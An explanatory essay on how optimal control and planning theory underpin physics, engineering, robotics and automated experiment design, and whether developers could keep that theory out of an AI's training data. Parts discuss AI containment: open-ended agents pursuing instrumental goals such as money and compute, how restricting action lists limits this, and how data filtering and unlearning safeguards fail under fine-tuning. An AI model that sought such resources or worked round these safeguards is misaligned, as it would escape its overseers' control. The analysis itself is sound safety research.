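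Schrödinger had used a similar substitution to get from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to the equation of quantum mechanics. Kappen calls the connection superficial, since the quantum wave function is complex and corresponds to two coupled real equations instead of one. But control theorists can still use physicists' approximation methods.

*The response field approach to path integral control* (Stamatescu, 2026) continues this borrowing by applying a technique that physicists use to calculate how a random system responds to a small push. The technique introduces an extra variable, the response field, whose average is zero in ordinary physics. In a control problem, the average is proportional to the gradient of V, so the response field acts as the costate. If engineers recompute the best controller to allow for a later push, the system also moves differently before the push, whereas with the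 old controller only the motion afterwards changes, as in ordinary physics.

### Quantum pulses and image generators

In quantum control, physicists and chemists shape laser or microwave pulses to drive atoms and molecules into a chosen state. The wave function is the state, the Schrödinger equation gives its dynamics and the pulse is the control. GRAPE, a standard method for designing pulses in magnetic resonance, computes the state forwards in time and a costate backwards, then uses both to improve the pulse at each moment. Removing optimal control from an AI for physics would also remove quantum control.

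Machine learning has recently brought the same equations into much wider use. A diffusion model generates images, molecules or proteins by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (Berner, Richter and Ullrich, 2022) proves that the negative logarithm of the model's probability density satisfies an HJB equation when time is reversed. The optimal control pushes each sample towards more probable data, and a standard training objective for these models equals the negative of a control cost.

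Developers can also use control theory to adjust a finished model so that it favours outputs with a high reward r, such as molecules that bind strongly to a target. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual formulation. The objective subtracts ½u² per unit of time for a push of size u away from the model's original behaviour, and adds βr at the end, where β weights the reward. With suitable noise, the best control multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(βr). If two equally likely molecules have rewards of 1 and 0, β = 2 makes the first about seven times as likely as the second. "Adjoint" is another name for the costate. An earlier paper, *Adjoint Matching* (2024), relies on the HJB equation for its main proof.

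*Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) allows more general costs for changing the model, which lead to a fully nonlinear HJB equation. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) is a survey partly about control that also covers the use of diffusion models in protein design.

### What a reader of physics would know

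Someone who had studied mechanics but never control theory would know the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, how it relates to the best path, and ways of solving it. They would also know the costate, as momentum. If they treated the velocity as something to choose and the Lagrangian as a penalty to set, they could get the HJB equation by the short derivation above. If they had also studied some statistical physics, they would know how to average over random paths.

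They would still have only a special case of optimal control. Liberzon (2011) opens a textbook on the subject with a remark by Sussmann that control theory contains the classical calculus of variations, the mathematics behind stationary action. The larger subject also covers feedback, limits on the control and freely chosen goals. Mechanics is also of little help with the factory machine, which has two states and no smooth path between them. A mechanics course doesn't cover bandits, belief states or exploration, so a reader would have to find those elsewhere or work them out.

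However, developers of a scientific AI are unlikely to limit it to mechanics. If they wanted it to design proteins, they would probably include papers on diffusion models, some of which derive the HJB equation and refer readers to control textbooks.

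## Control theory in aircraft, factories, laboratories and robots

An AI that designs machines would need control theory to make many of them work at all, while one that designs proteins would encounter it mainly in derivations. NASA's X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984, was so unstable that no pilot could have flown it without its computers, which adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

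### Feedback and its standard tools

Feedback means measuring the result of one action and using the measurement to choose the next. The commonest way to do this is the PID controller, which adds up three responses to the error e, the gap between the target and the measurement:

control = Kp × e + Ki × (e accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Suppose a tank loses 10 watts for every degree it is above room temperature, and the target is 50 degrees above. With only the proportional term, at 40 watts per degree of error, the tank settles at 40 degrees above room temperature, where the 400 watts supplied equal the 400 watts lost. The integral term keeps growing while the tank is below the target, which removes the remaining error. The derivative term slows the approach to limit overshoot. A 2002 survey by Lane Desborough and Randy Miller found that 97% of over 11,000 industrial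 controllers were of this type.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best rule when the dynamics are linear and the cost adds up squared errors and squared effort. Take a cart at distance x from its mark, with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and a cost of x² + u² per step. If the lowest remaining cost is V = Px², the Bellman equation becomes

Px² = min over u of { x² + u² + P(x + u)² }

The bracket is smallest at u = −Px / (1 + P). Substituting this gives P² − P − 1 = 0, so P is 1.618, the golden ratio, and the best rule is u = −0.618x. Starting 10 units away, the cart moves to 3.8, then 1.5, then 0.6. The total cost is 162, compared with 200 for correcting the whole error at once and 214 for correcting 30% of it at each step.

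Each step multiplies the error by 0.382, so the error shrinks towards zero from any starting point. This proves that the system is stable, and the same calculation shows how far the designer can misjudge the motor's strength. If the motor is b times as strong as the designer thought, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.618b, and the error still shrinks as long as b is below 3.24. With b = 4 the cart overshoots further each time, from 10 to −14.7 to 21.7. The cart also swings back and forth forever if measurements reach the controller two steps late, and the swings grow if they arrive three steps late.

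A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements. It predicts the state from a model, then moves the prediction towards the measurement by a fraction that depends on how uncertain each is. Suppose an aircraft's position has a standard deviation of 30 metres when predicted from its motion sensors and 10 metres when measured by satellite. The fraction is 30² / (30² + 10²), or 0.9, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 9.5 metres. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the filter computes the exact belief state. If the cost is also quadratic, a controller can treat the estimate as the truth and still be optimal. The office robot that had to go and read a sign could not do this.

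Model predictive control (MPC) accounts for limits, such as how far a valve can open. At each step the controller uses a model to plan a series of moves within the limits, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again.

### Rockets and refineries

A rocket that lands on its engine must find a path that uses little fuel in a fraction of a second. Solvers can do this reliably if the problem is convex, which requires, among other things, that any average of two permitted plans is also permitted. Rocket engines break this condition because they cannot throttle down very far. If the minimum is 40% of full thrust, an engine can push left or right at 40%, but it cannot deliver the average of the two, which is zero.

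In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen got round this by introducing an extra variable, s, which must lie between 40% and 100% of full thrust. The thrust may be anything up to s, but fuel use is calculated as if the thrust were equal to s. This problem is convex, but it seems to permit plans that no engine could fly. Açıkmeşe and Ploen used Pontryagin's maximum principle to prove that, under mild conditions, the best plan always sets the thrust equal to s, so a real engine can fly it. In 2013 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Masten Space Systems tried the method on a small rocket, which changed course in flight to land on a pad about 750 metres away. Lars Blackmore, who led SpaceX's work on landing, wrote in 2016 that SpaceX's rockets use convex optimisation on board.

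Oil refineries adopted predictive control much earlier. Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker developed a version at Shell in the 1970s, and Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell counted more than 4,500 industrial applications by 1999. About two-thirds of those they could classify were in refining. The largest controller adjusted 283 inputs to manage 603 measured quantities.

Much of the profit from better control comes from running closer to a limit. If a product may contain at most 5% of an impurity and the level varies by 1 percentage point either way, the operators have to aim for 4%. If better control reduces the variation to 0.2 points, they can aim for 4.8% and spend less energy on purification. An AI without control theory could still work out the chemistry of the purification column, but it would have no systematic way to keep the impurity level near the limit.

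### Experiments that run on control

Physicists need control to get data from some experiments. A tokamak holds a hot plasma inside a ring of magnetic coils, and the tall plasma shapes that perform best drift up or down within milliseconds unless a controller adjusts the coils. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network in a simulator to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The network then produced several plasma shapes on the real machine, including two separate plasmas at once. A year later, Brendan Tracey and colleagues improved the accuracy of the shapes by up to 65% and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less.

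Later work turned from controlling the plasma's shape to preventing instabilities. In 2024 Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that estimates the chance of a tearing instability, which can end the experiment abruptly. The controller adjusts the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep that chance low and the pressure high. In October 2025 DeepMind and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced they would develop control methods for SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction.

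The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO detects tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. Google DeepMind (2025) says it relies on thousands of control systems. A controller that holds a mirror still also passes on sensor noise as small pushes on the mirror. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO*, this noise limits the detector's sensitivity below 30 Hz more than earthquakes or quantum effects do.

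*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), published in *Science* that September, describes a remedy based on reinforcement learning:

1. Measure how the real mirrors respond, and fit a model to the measurements.
2. Train a policy in simulation with the model. Filters separate the frequencies of interest, each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the scores.
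3. Convert the finished policy into code that runs in real time at the observatory.

Multiplying the scores stops the policy from neglecting one requirement. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their product is only 0.08. At the Livingston observatory in Louisiana, the new controller cut control noise between 10 and 30 Hz more than thirtyfold, and up to a hundredfold in parts of that range. LIGO calls this a proof of concept. The test covered one especially unstable loop, and GeekWire reports that the results came from about an hour of data.

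Quantum processors need control because their settings drift. In one common design, a microwave pulse operates on a quantum bit, or qubit, by rotating its state. If a pulse meant to rotate the state by 180 degrees is 1% too strong, the error is 1.8 degrees, which gives the wrong result about once in 4,000 tries. After ten pulses in a row, the error is 18 degrees and the result is wrong 2.4% of the time, which is much easier to measure. Calibration programs therefore repeat a pulse, measure the accumulated error, correct the setting and try again.

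The work grows quickly with the number of qubits, because neighbours disturb each other. In 2024 Paul Klimov and colleagues at Google optimised the operating frequencies of 68 qubits together and reduced errors by a factor of about 3.7 compared with unoptimised frequencies. In November 2025 Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues, also at Google, reported a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the settings while the processor runs. It learns from the signals the processor already produces for error correction. When the researchers deliberately added drift, the method made the error rate 3.5 times more stable.

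### Robots driven by language models

Robots usually divide control between fast and slow layers. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) describes the arrangement for the Unitree G1, a small humanoid with 29 joints. A learned policy chooses a target angle for every joint 50 times a second. Beneath it, a PID controller without the integral term runs 200 times a second and sets each motor's torque to

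Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's model of the same name, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a test on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in a container in the order the line needed. The Chinese journalist 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the robot succeeded 96% of the time after a few weeks of extra training. A companion model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The version of the companion model that Google DeepMind (2026) released in July can plan tasks lasting several minutes. Google did not disclose the number of trials or how fast the robot worked, so it's hard to compare the robot with a human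 worker.

General language models can now do some of this without specific training in robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated G1. Each model had five practice attempts per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

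Real robots are harder, but progress is fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test of two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system built for that purpose. It adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

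The scores show how much the lower layers matter, but not how a model without the theory would perform, because these models were trained on texts about control along with everything else. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, describes experiments in which GPT-6 Astra chose positions for a robot's hand and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. The model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When it tried to control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only 5 seconds because the model could not respond fast enough. Delay also caused the failure of the cart that received its measurements three steps late.

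### Controllers as sealed tools

Instead of teaching an AI control theory, developers could give it finished controllers to use, as a driver uses cruise control without knowing how it works. Whether this is enough depends on whether the AI has to operate, tune or design the controllers.

Sealed tools, which people can use without dealing with the inner workings, often work well for operating a machine. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* shows how to start a simulated G1 robot with a walking controller by typing the controller's name in a command, with no equations needed. But a tool that seals off too much can hinder its user. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements. When it controlled the same robot more directly, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test,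 compared with 30% for conventional robot software. These results come from a single set-up tested by a company that sells AI data and evaluation services, and the tests differed in more than the tool. Still, they fit the general pattern that engineers seal the joint controllers and let users control the movements.

Tuning can partly follow a recipe, which a program can carry out without any theory. In 1984 Karl Johan Åström and Tore Hägglund proposed briefly replacing the controller with a switch that pushes fully one way when the error is positive and fully the other way when it is negative, which makes the system oscillate. If a switch of 100 watts up or down makes a temperature swing by 2 degrees either way every 60 seconds, a standard formula gives an "ultimate gain" of 4 × 100 / (2π), or 64 watts per degree. A rule from 1942 then sets Kp at 0.6 times this, or 38, and derives the other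 two settings from the period.

Despite these recipes, however, many controllers in service work badly. Desborough and Miller rated only about a third of the controllers they assessed as acceptable or better, and operators had switched another third to manual. Bad settings are not always the cause. A sticking valve, for example, can produce steady oscillations that look like the result of bad settings, and an AI that knew only the recipes would keep retuning the controller even though no new settings would stop them.

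The middle position fails when someone designs a controller for a new machine, because someone has to know whether the machine can be controlled at all. Suppose an aircraft's deviation grows by 20% per step without correction, and the control surfaces can remove at most 1 unit per step. If the deviation exceeds 5 units, it grows by more than 1 unit per step, and no controller can bring it back. The designer has to change the aircraft or fit stronger actuators, and can't learn this from a controller tuned for another aircraft.

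Developers could supply a more general tool that takes the equations of any machine and a cost function and returns the best controller. Standard LQR software does this, and the training method used at LIGO does it for a much wider class of systems. But a tool that accepts any dynamics and any cost function can serve any goal, which is why planning theory was considered for exclusion. Economists have used LQR to study interest rates and government spending, and nothing in the matrices identifies the system as an economy. Sealing the tool would hide the method from the AI, but the AI could still apply it to anything it could model.

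### One plant or the whole world

A finished controller is much narrower than the theory behind it. The rule u = −0.618x has one input, one output and one aim. A larger motor might keep the cart on its mark more reliably, but the rule cannot produce a plan to get one because its model includes no way of doing so. A refinery's predictive controller replans all day, but it can only move the valves and heaters that engineers have connected to it. For regulators like these, engineers can often prove that the system will return to its target from any state within known limits.

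An agent with an open-ended goal has no fixed list of states or actions. It may find new tools, ask people for help, or pursue convergent instrumental goals such as money and computing power, as Hubinger expected even of a STEM AI. To do this, it needs a model that includes these things and actions that can reach them. A stability proof does not protect against this, because it covers only the system described in its equations.

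Robots driven by language models fall between these cases. The G1's joint controllers have fixed limits, and engineers can analyse each one. But the language model directing them can receive any instruction, and the robot may enter a room that nobody has described in equations. A proof that every joint reaches its target angle would therefore not show that the robot is doing something safe.

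## Choosing experiments as a planning problem

Someone has to decide what to measure with an instrument, even if a controller holds it steady. Experiments use up money, samples and machine time, and each result changes which experiment is worth doing next. An AI that runs a laboratory therefore faces a sequential decision problem much like the factory owner's. Without planning theory it could be a worse scientist, to a degree that depends on how far ahead a good experimenter has to plan.

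### Four tests or fifteen

Suppose a material changes its crystal structure at some temperature between 0 and 160 degrees, and is equally likely to do so in each of the 16 intervals of 10 degrees. Heating a fresh sample to a chosen temperature shows whether the change happens below it. Finding the right interval by testing 10 degrees, then 20, then 30 and so on takes 8.4 tests on average and can take 15. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, starting at 80 degrees, always takes four.

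The statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1956 how to compare experiments when the only purpose is to gain knowledge, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. The approach, now known as Bayesian experimental design, gives each experiment d a score, its expected information gain:

EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | d, y) ]

Here θ is the unknown quantity, y is the result, and E averages over the results that might occur. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. With 16 equally likely intervals, H is 4 bits. A test at 80 degrees leaves eight intervals, or 3 bits, whatever the result, so it gains 1 bit. A test at 10 degrees identifies the interval one time in 16 and otherwise leaves 15, so its expected gain is only 0.34 bits.

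Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, also give the score in another form:

EIG(d) = E[ log p(y | θ, d) − log p(y | d) ]

In this form, the best experiment is one whose result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if θ were known. If the test at 80 degrees gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its gain falls to 0.53 bits. A random display can trap an agent that seeks surprise, but its gain is zero because knowing θ doesn't make the next symbol any easier to predict.

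Either form requires the probability of every result under every hypothesis, so Lindley's score is another general method that can't be used without a model of the subject.

### The scientist's knowledge as a belief state

Choosing a series of experiments is a POMDP. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2021) sets out the correspondence as follows.

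| POMDP | Series of experiments |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The unknown quantity θ |
| Action | The next experiment |
| Observation | Its result |
| Belief state | The scientist's current probabilities for θ |
| Reward | Information gained, less any costs |

Shen and Huan proved that a policy has the same expected total reward whether the information from each experiment is rewarded separately or all of it is rewarded at the end. They also allow for a physical state, such as the position of a boat that carries the sensor, alongside the belief.

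The Bellman equation then applies, but solving it exactly is rarely practical. With ten possible experiments and two results for each, looking five runs ahead means considering 3.2 million sequences, and looking ten ahead means about 10¹³.

Most laboratories therefore simplify the problem. A batch design fixes every experiment in advance. A greedy, or one-step, design picks the experiment with the highest immediate score, observes the result and repeats. For the transition temperature, a batch would need all 15 tests to be sure of the answer. The one-step rule needs only four because it uses each result to choose the next test, and planning further ahead could not reduce that number.

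### Learning, optimising and training a designer

Active learning applies the same idea to machine learning by having a program choose which data to learn from. The program might request expert labels only for the images that would best distinguish its remaining hypotheses.

Bayesian optimisation instead aims to find the best setting of something, without necessarily understanding the rest. It keeps a probability distribution over how the result depends on the setting. A common rule is to try the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose a chemist's best yield so far is 70%. Recipe A will certainly give 72%, and recipe B is equally likely to give 60% or 80%. B has the lower average yield, but its expected improvement is 5 points and A's is 2, because the chemist can return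 to the old recipe if B gives 60%. As in bandit problems, uncertainty makes an option more attractive.

Calculating the best next experiment can take too long when a person is waiting for the next question in a survey. Foster and colleagues moved the computation to before the experiment, by training a neural network as follows:

1. Draw a true value of θ at random from the prior.
2. Let the network choose a series of experiments, and simulate their results.
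3. Score how well the whole series distinguishes the true θ from other values drawn at random.
4. Adjust the network to raise the score, and repeat.

The trained network takes the results so far and chooses the next experiment in milliseconds. Because the score covers the whole series of experiments, the network can learn to choose a less informative experiment now when it leads to more informative ones later.

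Newer methods extend this approach. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) rewards information only about chosen quantities, so a chemist who wants a reaction rate doesn't use runs just to learn a sensor's calibration. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also trains its policy on the total information from a series of experiments. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites ALINE and JADAI, which jointly learn to choose experiments and interpret the results.

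### Robots that choose their own experiments

The first robot scientist worked out which genes in yeast control the steps of a known chemical pathway. It chose each trial to minimise the expected experimental cost, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy was competitive with human performance and cost a third as much as always running the cheapest trial and a hundredth as much as choosing trials at random.

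Its later version, Adam, looked for the genes encoding 13 yeast enzymes that its database did not link to any gene. Adam generated 20 hypotheses, and its experiments supported 12 for which the database held no evidence. The literature already contained strong evidence for six of the 20. For one enzyme, whose genes had been a puzzle for about 50 years, manual tests confirmed all three of Adam's candidate genes.

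The A-Lab in Berkeley makes inorganic powders. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, and software identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave the lab 57 target compounds. For each one, models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. If none gave a yield above 50%, an active-learning program chose new ingredients based on the observed reactions and computed energies.

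In 17 days and 353 experiments, the A-Lab made 36 of the targets, by the paper's corrected count. Most of these, 30, came from published recipes, and the other six came from active learning. For one compound, active learning raised the yield by about 70% through a route that avoided two intermediate products with little tendency to react further.

The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none was new. In their view, about two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, while the predictions gave each element its own position. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. Robert Palgrave, one of these critics, had raised concerns online soon after the original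 paper appeared (Chemistry World, 2024). Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to those concerns in December 2023 that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match the best human analysis.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained that "new" had meant new to the platform and not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that a robot can make specified compounds, but not that it can discover new ones. The dispute also exposes a weakness in any closed loop, where a program that misreads its results updates to the wrong belief and uses it to choose the next experiments.

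By 2026, researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden had updated Eve, Adam's successor, with language models and automated reasoning. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the system identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its knowledge.

Google's AI agents design molecules and test them with a liquid-handling robot. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, by the Chinese journalist 张 (2026), describes software that tracks the robot arm, the reagents and the liquid in every well, and checks each instruction for collisions and empty containers before the robot moves. In one screen the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but controls showed that it didn't recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists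 still review the molecules and protocols and supervise the robot.

Such successes are still fairly isolated. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "often anecdotal", and contrasts biology with mathematics, where a program can check many candidates with very little effort.

### When one step ahead is enough

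One-step choice often works well, and *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives two conditions under which it is guaranteed to. The expected benefit of a test must never be negative, and it must never rise as other results come in. The second condition, adaptive submodularity, is a precise form of diminishing returns. If both hold, choosing k tests one step at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best policy with k tests, however far ahead that policy looks.

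At any point, the k tests of the best policy could together close the gap between the chooser's current total and the best total. Because returns diminish, at least one available test must be worth at least 1/k of that gap immediately, and the one-step chooser takes a test at least that good. After k tests, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is always less than 1/e.

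Suppose two sensors each cover a separate area of 6 square kilometres, and a third covers 4 square kilometres of each area. A one-step chooser that can place two sensors places the third one first, because it covers 8 square kilometres, and then adds 2 more with one of the others. The total is 10 square kilometres, or 83% of the 12 that the first two sensors would cover together. The guarantee for two choices is at least 75% of the best possible coverage.

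A one-step chooser can make up for much of its short-sightedness by running more tests. With twice as many tests as the planner, it is guaranteed at least 86% of the planner's benefit, and with three times as many, at least 95%. If its picks are imperfect but always worth at least half as much as the best available test, it is still guaranteed at least 39% with the same number of tests as the planner.

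Information gain doesn't always satisfy the second condition. Suppose a chemist has two molecules, each equally likely to be left-handed or right-handed, and wants to know only whether they match. Measuring one molecule gives no information about this, but once that is done, the benefit of measuring the other rises from zero to one bit. The chemist can also compare the molecules directly with a crude test that is right 60% of the time, which gives 0.03 bits. A one-step chooser allowed two tests will make the crude comparison twice and gain 0.06 bits, when measuring both molecules would have given the full bit.

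*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows the same problem on a larger scale. When n hypotheses are divided into groups and a scientist wants to know only which group is right, choosing experiments by information gain can require on the order of n / log n times as many as the best policy.

The remedy keeps the one-step rule but changes the score. The new score counts the pairs of hypotheses from different groups that a result would break up by ruling out at least one member. The two molecules have four possible combinations and four such pairs. Measuring one molecule breaks up three of the pairs, so that measurement now gets a positive score. With this score, the expected cost is at most the lowest possible expected cost multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the least likely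 hypothesis. In simulated experiments on how people choose between lotteries, a fast version of the method beat information gain when the parameters of each theory were known, but did slightly worse when they were uncertain.

### When looking further ahead pays

Foster and colleagues give a simple example in which a planner does better than a one-step chooser. The task is to divide a line as evenly as possible with two points. The one-step chooser puts the first at ½ and the second at ¼ or ¾, leaving one segment half the length of the line. The planner puts them at ⅓ and ⅔. The planner's advantage depends on knowing that there will be exactly two points. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that one-step design suits projects whose total number of experiments is unknown.

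Looking only one step ahead can also fail in Bayesian optimisation. In *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019) show a one-step rule with two tries that picks the middle of a range, then the middle of the left half, and misses a peak on the right. Their method works out the best batch for all the remaining tries, runs one experiment from it, then works out a new batch. It clearly outperformed one-step rules and ran only slightly slower. They also warn that planning too far ahead can make results worse in practice, because the model is always somewhat wrong.

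Looking ahead matters more when an experiment changes what the scientist can do later. Suppose dissolving the last sample would give 1 bit of information, while X-raying it would give 0.8 bits about something else and leave it intact. A scientist who considers only the next experiment dissolves the sample and gets 1 bit, while one who plans ahead X-rays it first, then dissolves it, and gets 1.8 bits. Golovin and Krause's theorem doesn't directly cover experiments that alter the object of study.

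Choosing experiments is hardest when many steps yield nothing by themselves. Golovin and Krause call some of these cases "treasure hunting" problems. In them, the results of several tests together encode where the treasure is, but no single result helps. They proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no fast algorithm can do well on all such problems. A method that looks only one step ahead fails on them, but so would any practical planner without some knowledge of how the results encode the location.

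### A fixed list of permitted experiments

Developers could build an AI that only picks the next experiment, one step ahead, from a list that people have approved. It would resemble Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. The experiment-picking AI would probably work well for measuring properties, comparing theories and improving recipes. It would waste some experiments, which matters little when heating powders in a furnace but a great deal when the experiments involve patients or space missions.

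People can also build much of the necessary foresight into the list. If growing a crystal yields no information until someone scans it, "grow and scan" can be a single entry. A rule can require X-rays before any test that destroys the sample.

However, the list limits what the system can achieve. Slow reactions held back 11 of the A-Lab's failed targets. Regrinding the powders and heating them further was standard practice, but it was not among the active-learning program's options. When the researchers did this by hand, they made two more of the targets. They could have added regrinding to the list, but they could not have added techniques that had not been invented yet.

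Some science also requires years of preparation before the first useful result. LIGO's founders worked for decades before it detected a gravitational wave in 2015, and a rule that scores only the next measurement would not have selected the project. If a system plans only one step ahead, people would have to do the long-term planning themselves. Work is already normally divided this way. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* describes laboratories in which a human sets the objective and the system plans the runs, and it describes full autonomy as currently out of reach.

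Restricting the list of actions does more for safety than shortening the horizon. A network trained by Foster and colleagues' method plans many experiments ahead, but it can only output another experiment. A one-step chooser whose list included "run any program" or "order any material" would be much harder to contain. The short horizon still helps in one way, because a one-step chooser doesn't score an experiment on the further options it would open up. But even a one-step chooser needs Bayes' rule, a model and a score for each action. Developers who wanted this kind of scientist would have to restrict what it can do, and could leave most of planning theory in its training data.

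## Removing the theory from training data

Developers who still wanted an AI without planning theory would have to keep the theory out of its training data. A language model learns mostly from text, much of it from the web, so the direct method is data filtering, which means finding and removing the unwanted material before the model learns from it. Several teams have tried this with biology, medicine and computer hacking. None of their experiments removed planning theory, so any estimate of the effect of removing it is an extrapolation.

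### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. It has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, the blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, and about 92% of documents pass this way.
2. A classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest. Documents that score above a threshold are left out.

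The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. For a stricter filter, developers can skip the classifier and drop everything the blocklist catches.

Filters can also work on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two methods. With masking, the model still reads an unwanted token but doesn't learn to predict it. With removal, a blank marker replaces the token. Either method can filter a sentence on a disease outbreak in a news report about a war and leave the rest unchanged. The classifier that identifies unwanted tokens has to read the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program.

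### What filtering has achieved

O'Brien's team trained models on filtered and unfiltered text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the biology the filter was meant to remove, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one got 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, no better than guessing. It lowered the average score on general tests by only half a percentage point.

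The gap in the filtered models' knowledge was fairly durable. The team fine-tuned the finished models, or trained them further, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The gap persisted for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred.

Most of those earlier safeguards rely on unlearning, which is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. The knowledge tends to remain in the model, so a little more training makes it usable again.

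The filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt, and they did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal processing of a topic, prevented this, but it soon failed when the team fine-tuned the model on unrelated text. No defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

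Rathi and Radford's results are stronger. They filtered medicine out of the training data while trying to keep biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, with the largest model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not harm their performance in other sciences. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

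Any filter misses some of its targets. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used knowledge localisation to deal with this, steering unwanted knowledge into one part of the network and then deleting that part. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer's parameters for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off and trained the rest of the network. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

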